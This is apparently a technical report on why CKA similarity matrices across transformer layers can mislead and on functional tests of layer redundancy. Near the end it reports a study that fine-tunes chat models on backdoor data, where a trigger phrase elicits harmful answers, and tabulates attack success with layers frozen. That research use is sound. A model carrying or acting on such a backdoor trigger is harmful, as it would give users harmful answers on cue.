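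CKA between two layers can be above 0.999 even when 99 of a text's 100 tokens have changed completely. Suppose the first token has norm 1,000 and is identical in both layers. The other 99 have norm 10 and point in random directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions, and the second layer gives them new random directions. By the theorem, the leading direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length. After centring, the first token contributes a term of norm 990,000 to each Gram matrix, while the other tokens together contribute one of about 1,000, so CKA depends almost entirely on the first token.

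If the other 99 tokens stay exactly the same between two layers and only the first changes, from norm 10 to norm 1,000, CKA between the layers is about 0.1. A sharp boundary can therefore mark only the layer at which one token's norm rises or falls sharply.

These scores come from the ordinary formula. A single extreme token does not affect the debiased score, but if the first example uses two texts whose first tokens are extreme in the same direction, its debiased score is also above 0.999.

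The switch may still coincide with a real change in computation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that many attention heads begin to attend mostly to the first token at about the depth where that token's norm jumps, and they use these changes to divide the network into three phases. A boundary at that depth could then be meaningful, but a CKA matrix dominated by the first token can't confirm it, so the boundary must also appear when CKA is computed on the other tokens.

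### Dropping the extreme tokens

The simplest control is to delete the first token's row from every activation matrix and recompute CKA. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself. If it is always the same start marker, its activations are identical for every text, so deleting its row removes no information about the texts.

Whether that is enough depends on the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first principal component's share of the variance at a middle layer, before and after dropping the first position. They recomputed the component after each deletion. They used about 10,000 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in passages of at most 128 tokens.

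| Model | Layer, counting from 0 | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 12 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 of 12 | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 16 of 32 | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without start marker | 16 of 32 | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 76.5% | 66.7% |

The GPT-2 result fits Sun, Chen and colleagues' finding that only the first token in GPT-2 has massive activations. In Pythia-160M and Qwen-2.5-7B, some later tokens must also have extreme values, though Delisle and Tan don't list them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the result depends on whether the software adds a start marker. Without the marker, extreme values appear at later positions, and dropping the first token barely helps.

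Gemma-2-2B has a different problem. Excluding special tokens as well as the first position reduced the share to 14.9%, probably because the software pads short passages on the left, so position 0 often holds padding and the start marker comes later.

Finding the extreme tokens by their norms is safer. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed tokens whose norm exceeded 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens, roughly one in 128, and reduced the first component's share from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 removed no tokens and left the share at 75%, while a cutoff of 5 reduced it to 8%. CKA requires the same rows at every layer, so a token that is extreme at any layer should be removed from all layers.

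A relative cutoff also works for models such as Gemma 7B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its first token's norm is large from the start and stands out in the middle layers because the other tokens' norms shrink.

The deletion has to happen after the model has run, because models depend on these values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average values had almost no effect. Removing the first token from the text also changes the computation, and the next token may take on the extreme values instead.

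Plotting the first component's share of the variance at every layer shows where to expect a false block. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that this share was 21% at layer 1, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. It stayed above 87% until layer 8 and fell to 45% by layer 10. In three untrained copies of the model, it was between about 4% and 5% at every layer. When the variances are squared, the trained model's first component would account for almost all of the CKA score between any two layers from 3 to 8. If the same tokens are extreme in all these layers, the layers will form a block even if their other components differ.

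Vision transformers can have the same problem on image patches. In DINOv2-base, the first principal component explained 96.2% of the variance between patches at layer 8. In a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens the model can use for storage, it explained 4.0%. Comparing the two versions' CKA matrices would be a good test of whether this component produces a block in the first, although the models were trained separately and may differ in other ways.

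If removing the extreme tokens makes a block disappear, the matrix provides no evidence of a block among the remaining tokens. If the block remains, the tokens that make up most of the text share the pattern, but accumulation in the residual stream may still be the cause.

### Normalising rows and removing components

Dividing every token's vector by its length keeps all the tokens and prevents long vectors from dominating. One extreme token in a hundred would then usually have little influence, but a larger group pointing the same way could still produce a block, as with the cosine kernel in image networks.

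Gahtan and colleagues normalised tokens before averaging them over each passage. This raised the average CKA from 0.68 to 0.88 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first token's norm reaches 310 times that of the others, and from 0.44 to 0.78 in Gemma-3-12B. Extreme tokens make the layers that contain them look alike, but they also make those layers look different from layers without them, so reducing their influence can raise the average. In OLMo-2-7B, the first token's norm is never more than 1.5 times that of the others, and the average was 0.88 both before and after normalisation, so high similarity between layers doesn't require massive activations.

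These figures are for passages averaged over their tokens, so the first token's influence depends on the passage's length. Its weight in the average is a tenth in a text of 10 tokens and a hundredth in a text of 100. An extreme first token can therefore make CKA sensitive to text length, even if the token never changes.

Removing the leading principal component takes one direction out of every token's representation but keeps all the tokens. This helps when it is unclear which tokens are responsible, but it also deletes any information ordinary tokens carry in that direction. It is better to delete the extreme tokens first and then remove components from what remains. In Gahtan and colleagues' sixteen models, removing one component left the average CKA above what equal, uncorrelated updates would give, so most of the similarity between layers is not confined to a single direction.

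Removing the leading component may leave most of what the model uses intact. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) finds that GPT-2's final layer has only 1.4 effective dimensions, yet keeping only the 32 largest components raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269. The matrix computed without the leading component can therefore be a better guide to what the model uses than the original matrix, although it still favours the largest remaining components.

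### Comparing updates instead of states

Comparing the layers' updates instead of their states removes the running sum they share. If a block in the state similarity matrix disappears from the update matrix, the layers were similar because they carried the same content forward. If the block remains, the layers' updates also arrange the inputs in similar ways. Gahtan and colleagues found that updates are about as similar to one another on average as states are, which agrees with their result that uncorrelated updates can't explain the measured similarity.

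Massive activations can mislead here too. CKA ignores signs, because $(-U)(-U)^\top = UU^\top$, so if one layer writes an extreme value and a later layer cancels it, the CKA between their updates will be close to 1. In LLaMA2-7B, the update matrix should have a bright cell far from the diagonal, between layers 2 and 31, even though layer 31 undoes what layer 2 did. The same applies to any content that one layer writes and another erases, so deleting the extreme tokens solves only part of the problem.

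CKA is also unaffected by the size of an update, so a layer that barely changes the stream counts as much as one that rewrites it. The update norms should therefore be reported with the CKA matrix. CKA can also score two layers' updates as similar when they write the same arrangement of inputs into different directions, which later layers will read differently. Similar updates are stronger evidence of shared computation than similar states, but they don't prove it.

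Subtracting one saved state from the next loses small updates when the values are large. In the common bfloat16 number format, values near 2,000 are 8 apart, so a change of 1 in a massive dimension disappears. Directly recording the attention and MLP outputs avoids this problem. In models that normalise these outputs before adding them to the stream, the normalised version is the one to record.

### Per-token cosine similarity

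*Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) argues that a simpler measure than CKA is enough for transformers, because residual connections should keep the shared coordinates from rotating much between layers. The measure is the cosine similarity between an input's vectors at two layers, averaged over inputs.

The paper tests this on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, using one vector per image with the mean vector subtracted. On two image datasets, cosine similarity to the last layer followed the same trend as CKA. Since only CKA ignores rotations, the paper concludes that the layers differ by little or no rotation. This is reasonable evidence for that model, but the two measures can follow the same trend even with some rotation. Results from a small image classifier also may not carry over to large language models, where the logit lens often fails at early layers.

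A cosine average gives every token equal weight. In the example with one fixed extreme token and 99 that change completely, the average is about 0.01, while CKA is above 0.999. Extreme tokens should be left out when calculating the mean for centring. In the example, the extreme token shifts the mean by 10 units, which is the length of an ordinary token. Subtracting this mean adds the same component to all 99 ordinary tokens in both layers, which raises their average cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.5.

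Without centring, a dimension that is large on every token can dominate the cosine similarity, as in LLaDA-8B. Cosine similarity also doesn't remove the effect of accumulation. If the updates are orthogonal and equal in length, the dot product of a token's states i and j is proportional to 1 + i, and their lengths are proportional to $\sqrt{1+i}$ and $\sqrt{1+j}$. Their cosine similarity is therefore $\sqrt{(1+i)/(1+j)}$, the same as for CKA.

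Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, object to using cosine similarity to judge which layers matter. They prove that removing a layer can reduce a transformer's accuracy from 100% to zero even when that layer changes its input by an arbitrarily small angle, because later layers amplify the change. Similarly, in OLMo, layer 16 barely changes the direction of its input, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

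In three language models, the correlation between the cosine similarity score and the change in accuracy after removing a layer ranged from −0.15 to −0.46. Hinostroza and colleagues did not test CKA, but their argument also applies to it, because a small change to the residual stream can leave both measures close to 1.

Cosine similarity works best alongside CKA. If CKA is high and the cosine is low after removing the extreme tokens, the layers may hold the same arrangement in different directions. If the cosine is high and CKA is low, the first things to check for are a shared vector or a few inputs with outsized influence on CKA.

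## Testing whether the layers of a block do the same work

People draw three conclusions from a block: the model could do without some of its layers, the layers perform the same operation, and something new begins at the boundary. None of these follows from the others. Layers that perform the same operation may all be needed, just as long division repeats one operation for every digit but gives the wrong answer if a step is skipped. A layer that adds almost nothing to the residual stream may be easy to remove even if its operation is very different from its neighbours'. The fine-tuned ALBERT models had a boundary even though the layers on either side had identical weights. Each claim needs its own functional test, an experiment that removes, swaps, merges or replaces layers and measures the effect on the model's behaviour.

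### Similar states can hide different updates

The patterns u, v and w from the earlier example each split the four inputs into two pairs in a different way. Suppose the residual stream starts with 10u in its first dimension, one layer adds v in the second, and the next adds w in the third. CKA between any two of the three states is above 0.999 because 10u is much larger than v and w, but CKA between the two updates is 0.

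Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question according to the sign of the second dimension. Removing the layer that writes v makes this dimension 0 for every input, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though that layer's update is only a tenth the size of the stream.

Conversely, if a layer writes 10w into a dimension that no later layer reads, CKA between the states before and after it is 0.71, but removing the layer doesn't change the model's output. CKA depends on how large an update is and how it arranges the inputs. Whether the model needs the update depends on what later layers do with it, which can't be determined from the activations of the two layers being compared.

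### What deletion, swapping and replacement measure

Let f and g be the updates that two adjacent layers compute from the stream x. The normal model and three altered versions produce:

| Version | Stream after the two positions |
|---|---|
| normal | x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) |
| second layer deleted | x + f(x) |
| layers swapped | x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) |
| second layer replaced by a copy of the first | x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)) |

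If the two layers' updates, f and g, are small enough that neither has much effect on the other, both orders turn an input x into roughly x + f(x) + g(x). Swapping the layers is then harmless even if f and g have nothing in common. The test therefore shows whether the order matters, not whether the layers do the same thing.

Replacement is a better test of whether two layers perform the same operation, because it puts a copy of the first layer, f, in place of the second, g. But replacement may also do little damage if the model works about as well without g, so it should be compared with deletion. If the model performs better with the copy than with no layer in the second position, the copy is doing at least part of the second layer's work.

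Deleting layers one at a time can miss another kind of redundancy. If two layers can each supply the same necessary information, performance drops only when both are deleted. A drop far larger than the sum of the drops from deleting each layer alone is a sign that the layers can substitute for each other, although it can also occur when errors build up.

Most experiments on language models have deleted or swapped layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. By the argument above, the swaps are weak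 evidence that adjacent layers do similar work.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and measured the effects on later computations and on the output. Skipping a layer in the second half had much smaller effects than skipping one in the first half. Layers in the second half also contributed much less relative to the residual stream.

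*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies this method to protein language models. To skip layer s, it passes the layer's input on unchanged, so that $\bar{x}_s = \bar{x}_{s-1}$, and runs the remaining layers as usual. It compares the later representations with those of the unmodified model. The paper also reports the similarity between layers for each model, so readers can compare the effect of skipping a layer with the similarity matrix.

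More recent figures from Usama and Jung suggest that even the least important layers contribute to the model's predictions. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has a perplexity of 6.67, skipping one of layers 7 to 17 (counting from 0) raised perplexity by about 4 on average. Skipping one of layers 22 to 24 raised it by 118.5. A late layer can therefore have a large effect on the output even if few layers follow it.

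### One repeated layer in place of several

Jacobs and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the layers of a block share an operation. They trained a substitute for DINOv2, called Raptor, which replaces each of their max-cut segments with a single layer and applies it as many times as the segment had layers. With two segments, one layer runs seven times and the other five, so Raptor does about as much computation as DINOv2 with only two sets of layer weights.

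Matching the final output would not be enough, because the substitute could reach it by a different route. Raptor therefore has to reproduce the activations after every layer. If $a_l(x)$ are the original activations after layer l and $\tilde{a}_l(x)$ are Raptor's, training reduces

$$\sum_{l=1}^{12} \|\tilde{a}_l(x) - a_l(x)\|_F$$

averaged over images. Early in training, each repeated layer sometimes receives the original model's activations as input, which makes the task easier. Later it has to work from its own previous output. When the researchers trained it only on the original activations, accuracy was 3.9%, because small errors accumulated once the layer had to run on its own.

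They then tested the frozen models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers or predictors trained on the activations. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a score for labelling each part of an image (higher is better), and the error in estimating distances (lower is better).

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
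| Raptor, 2 repeated layers | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 repeated layers | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 repeated layers | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two repeated layers recovered 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and three recovered 98%. Scores fell further on the other two tasks, which depend on detail in every part of the image. Two repeated layers kept 83% of the segmentation score, and even four did worse than the small DINOv2 on both tasks. A repeated layer can evidently approximate a run of layers well enough to classify images, but it loses some of the finer information.

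The repeated layer isn't quite the same at every step, because a small network rescales its attention output, MLP output and final result depending on which original layer it is approximating. Adding this network raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an intermediate stage of development. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the layers share an operation, with adjustments for depth.

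#### Do the boundaries matter?

To test whether the choice of segments mattered, Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned another vision transformer to 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They trained Raptor models on the max-cut division into two, three and four segments, on 10 random contiguous divisions, and on 10 random divisions that broke up the order of the layers. The advantage mentioned earlier, often more than one standard deviation, is modest support for the max-cut boundaries, because twelve layers can be cut into two contiguous segments in only 11 ways, and a cut can be one standard deviation above average without being the best of them.

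The swaps in DINOv2 replaced one, two or three layers with copies of other layers. They showed a clearer difference, preserving accuracy when the copies came from the same segment but not when they came from a different one.

Distance could explain part of this result. With the two-segment division, two layers in the same segment are 2.5 steps apart on average, and two layers in different segments are 6 steps apart. If copies work less well the further they are from their original position, replacements from the same segment would work better even in a model where the similarity between layers falls smoothly with distance. A better comparison would hold the distance fixed, for example by replacing layer 7 with a copy of layer 6 and, separately, with a copy of layer 8, which lies across the boundary. Deleting layer 7 would provide another baseline.

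The segments also come from cosine similarity. A CKA matrix of the same model could have different boundaries, so these experiments don't directly validate CKA blocks.

#### What makes layers easy to replace

Jacobs and colleagues also varied how similar the layers were by training vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with different rates of stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips layers. Higher rates made layers more similar and made it easier for a three-layer Raptor to reproduce their activations. Accuracy rose in both the original models and the substitutes. The comparison excluded models with rates of 0.7 and above, which disrupted training. Random skipping plausibly makes layers more interchangeable because each layer receives inputs from several depths during training.

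Across these models, similarity predicted well how closely Raptor fitted. But the skipping rate affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that the block with the most similar layers within a single model is the easiest to replace.

Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained models better than those of trained models, even though each untrained layer has its own random weights. A good fit therefore shows that one layer can imitate a run of layers, perhaps because the run changes its input in a simple way, but not that training produced several copies of one operation. The ImageNet accuracy is more informative because the substitute must also preserve what the trained model learned.

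### A transformer that really does reuse one layer

In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) introduced bViT, which applies a single layer 12 or 24 times. Because every step uses the same layer, bViT is well suited to testing whether a similarity matrix can reveal shared operations. They trained it from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with standard vision transformers of the same width and depth.

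| Width | Steps | Standard model | One repeated layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% |

At a width of 768, repeating one layer reduced the number of parameters from 86.6 million to 8.6 million and lowered performance by one percentage point. The narrow model's performance fell far more. Running its layer for 18 steps instead of 12 made little difference, but widening it helped steadily. With six different layers, each used twice, the narrow model reached 78.1%, nearly the same as with 12 different layers.

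In bViT, which repeats one operation, the class token's representation changed smoothly from step to step, and its CKA similarity fell as the steps got further apart. The standard model of the same width had a slightly sharper change near its last layers. Layers that perform exactly the same operation can therefore produce a fading band in the CKA matrix instead of a single block. ALBERT also had a boundary between identical layers, so neither the presence nor the absence of a block shows whether layers do the same work.

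The same weights also did different work at different steps. Accuracy was low when the model was stopped before about step six, and rose sharply when it ran longer. Attention located the main object best around the middle of the run, then got worse at this while classification was still improving.

Byra and colleagues tested this further by splitting each weight matrix into its singular directions and deleting the ones that mattered least. When they removed 60% of the directions from the matrix that produces attention's values, accuracy was about 54% if they chose the directions separately for each step and 23% if they made one choice for all steps. Accuracy also fell when they used the directions chosen for one step at another. The operation was the same at every step, but its effect depended on the state it received. Layers can therefore apply the same operation without doing the same work,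 and a test of either has to use the inputs that the layers normally receive.

### Removing similar layers from language models

Compression studies often treat the layers in a block as redundant. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, computed CKA heatmaps for Llama and Vicuna models and found strong similarity among the middle layers. The first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest, so the method leaves them unchanged.

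CKA has little influence on the merging itself. Starting near the output, the method combines a growing run of layers into one and compares the model's final hidden states with the original ones on 10 text samples. It extends the run while their cosine similarity stays above a threshold, then starts a new run. If $\theta_l$ are the weights of the layer that remains, merging the next m layers into it gives

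$$\theta_l^* = \theta_l + \sum_{i=l+1}^{l+m} (\theta_i - \theta_l)$$

After merging, the researchers retrained the model briefly with LoRA, which learns small additions to the existing weights. They compared the result with Shortened-LLM, which deletes the layers whose removal raises perplexity least and then also retrains the model. They scored each model by its average accuracy on seven reasoning and question-answering tasks.

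| Model | Original | Merging, 20% removed | Shortened-LLM, 20% | Merging, 35% removed | Shortened-LLM, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 66.8 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 65.9 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 53.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 70.2 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 69.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 68.3 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 59.6 | 60.1 |

Merging usually did better, though at 35% it did worse in two of the five models. At 20%, it removed 6 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers, mostly by combining layers 25 to 30 (counting from 0). The method works downwards from the output, so it tends to merge late layers first whatever the heatmap looks like. These results show that the method can shorten a model, but they don't test whether the layers inside a CKA block are redundant.

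Retraining also accounts for much of the final accuracy. LLaMA3-8B lost 15 points when 20% of its layers were removed, falling to 55.4, and rose to 67.0 after retraining. The initial drop shows that the removed layers were not redundant.

Usama and Jung removed half the layers from 13 language models. They grouped similar layers by spectral clustering and kept the layer in each group that changed the direction of its input most. Although they call the method fusion, it deletes the other layers and then retrains the model with LoRA. Their main baseline, ShortGPT, deletes the layers that change the direction of their input least, without grouping layers first. The accuracies below are averages over five reasoning benchmarks.

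| Model | Original perplexity | Groups | ShortGPT | Original accuracy | Groups | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 26.7 | 44.9 | 72.9 | 55.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 35.3 | 42.8 | 74.6 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 24.2 | 32.5 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 32.2 | 28.4 | 73.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |

Grouping gave significantly lower perplexity than ShortGPT in ten of the 13 models, tied in two and did worse on Mistral-7B. It also beat three methods that merge or share weights between neighbouring layers in the same ten models. Choosing layers by similarity limited the increase in perplexity, but perplexity after retraining was still 2.7 to 6.6 times that of the original models, so half the layers were not redundant.

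With the same groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the layer most similar to the others in its group gave a perplexity of 450, while keeping only the layer that changed its input most gave 35. If the layers in a group did the same work, the choice of which one to keep would hardly affect perplexity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, retraining reversed which layer was better to keep. Before retraining, keeping the most similar layer gave a perplexity of 288, and keeping the layer that changed its input most gave 2,280. After retraining, the perplexities were 35.0 and 26.7, respectively. A result after retraining indicates how well the remaining layers can learn to compensate, so a claim of redundancy should rest on the result before retraining.

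### Does CKA choose layers better than simpler criteria?

Usama and Jung are among the few to compare CKA with alternatives under the same conditions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they removed half the layers using several grouping methods, keeping the layer most similar to the others in each group. These results come from a single run, after retraining:

| How layers were grouped | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| cosine similarity, any layers | 35.0 |
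| no groups (ShortGPT) | 42.5 |
| CKA, any layers | 48.9 |
| CKA, contiguous segments only | 82.9 |
| contiguous runs of equal size | 99.6 |

The contiguous CKA segments are closest to what this report calls blocks. They were better than arbitrary runs of equal size but much worse than ShortGPT, which doesn't use a similarity matrix. Cosine similarity also did better than CKA when groups could include non-adjacent layers.

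The pattern didn't hold in four models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B), where cosine similarity put 46–58% of the layers into one group. The method therefore switches to CKA for these models, where cosine would have raised perplexity by an average of 25.3. In the other nine, CKA would have raised it by 9.3. CKA is useful here as a fallback, but the improvements over ShortGPT in most models are not evidence for CKA.

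A more careful CKA matrix might do better. The standard one applied the ordinary formula to averaged representations of 512 texts. Computing CKA on individual tokens instead improved Mistral-7B's perplexity from 32.2 to 29.9, but ShortGPT's was still lower, at 28.4. The token version was worse than the cosine default on Qwen2.5-7B (36.8 against 26.7) and Llama-3.1-8B (41.2 against 35.3). None of these comparisons used debiased CKA or removed extreme tokens first.

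The benefit of any grouping also depended on how many layers the researchers removed. With a third of the layers gone, ShortGPT reached a perplexity of 12.3 on Qwen2.5-7B and the grouping method reached 12.5. So for modest pruning, a similarity matrix adds little beyond a score for each layer. Measuring how much each deletion harms the model is also feasible, but the measurements must be repeated after every removal because they depend on which layers remain.

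### Do boundaries mark a change in processing?

Some evidence for this claim comes from fine-tuning. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* tests whether layers with low CKA to their neighbours, which it calls change-point layers, are also the layers that fine-tuning affects most. After fine-tuning a model, the researchers restored the original weights of a few consecutive layers at a time. A large rise in test loss meant that fine-tuning had made important changes to those layers.

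In five chat and instruction-tuned models, each fine-tuned on five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's average CKA with its neighbours and the resulting loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Fine-tuning therefore mattered most where CKA was lowest. In the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which has the same architecture as the chat version, the correlations were weak, from −0.31 to 0.15, so the link may depend on earlier instruction training. Both measures also use overlapping groups of neighbouring layers, so there are fewer independent data points than layers.

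The researchers then used CKA to choose layers before fine-tuning. Training only the five layers with the lowest CKA in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest, and came close to training the whole model. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on data containing a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model give harmful answers. They measured how often the attack succeeded when certain layers were frozen:

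| Model | No layers frozen | Five highest-CKA layers frozen | Five lowest-CKA layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

These interventions are useful, but depth could again explain the results. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, CKA was low between about layers 8 and 14 and high after layer 15. The comparison is therefore largely between earlier and later layers, and earlier layers may matter more for fine-tuning whether or not CKA drops there. Five randomly chosen layers from the first half would be a better control. A layer can also be easy to fine-tune without being where one kind of processing changes to another.

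A smaller experiment in the same paper tests processing more directly. The researchers removed the top three principal components at layer 12 of the LLaMA-2 chat model while it answered multiple-choice questions. The model began to discuss each option in turn instead of giving a conclusion. The same removal at layers 6 and 20 did not affect its final answers. This suggests that something specific happens around the CKA change, although the evidence comes from one model on one dataset.

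Processing can also change without a visible boundary. Csordás and colleagues found that the amount layers contribute to the stream changes clearly halfway through Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing across eight models, and they also place a transition at the start of the second half, where representations begin to align more closely with the model's vocabulary. Yet none of the similarity studies of Llama-3.1-8B described earlier found a sharp boundary in the middle. If the stream is already large, layers can start doing something different without changing its overall arrangement much.

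### Which test supports which claim

| Claim about a block | Test | Necessary comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Some layers are redundant | delete layers singly and together, without retraining | the same number of layers deleted elsewhere |
| Its layers perform the same operation | put a copy of one layer in another's place | deletion, and copies moved equally far across the boundary |
| One operation can stand in for the whole block | train one repeated layer to reproduce every state | runs of the same length that cross the boundary |
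| Its boundary marks a change in processing | make the same intervention at several steps on both sides | steps at similar depths with no drop in CKA |

The table omits swapping adjacent layers because the swap is harmless when each layer makes only a small update, whatever the layers compute. It also omits accuracy after retraining, which is evidence only that a shorter model can learn the task.

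Deleting a layer or replacing it with a copy of another layer in the block needs no training, so it makes sense to try these tests first. A block of eight layers allows eight single deletions and 56 such replacements. Training a repeated layer is worth the compute only if the model performs better with layers replaced than with them deleted.
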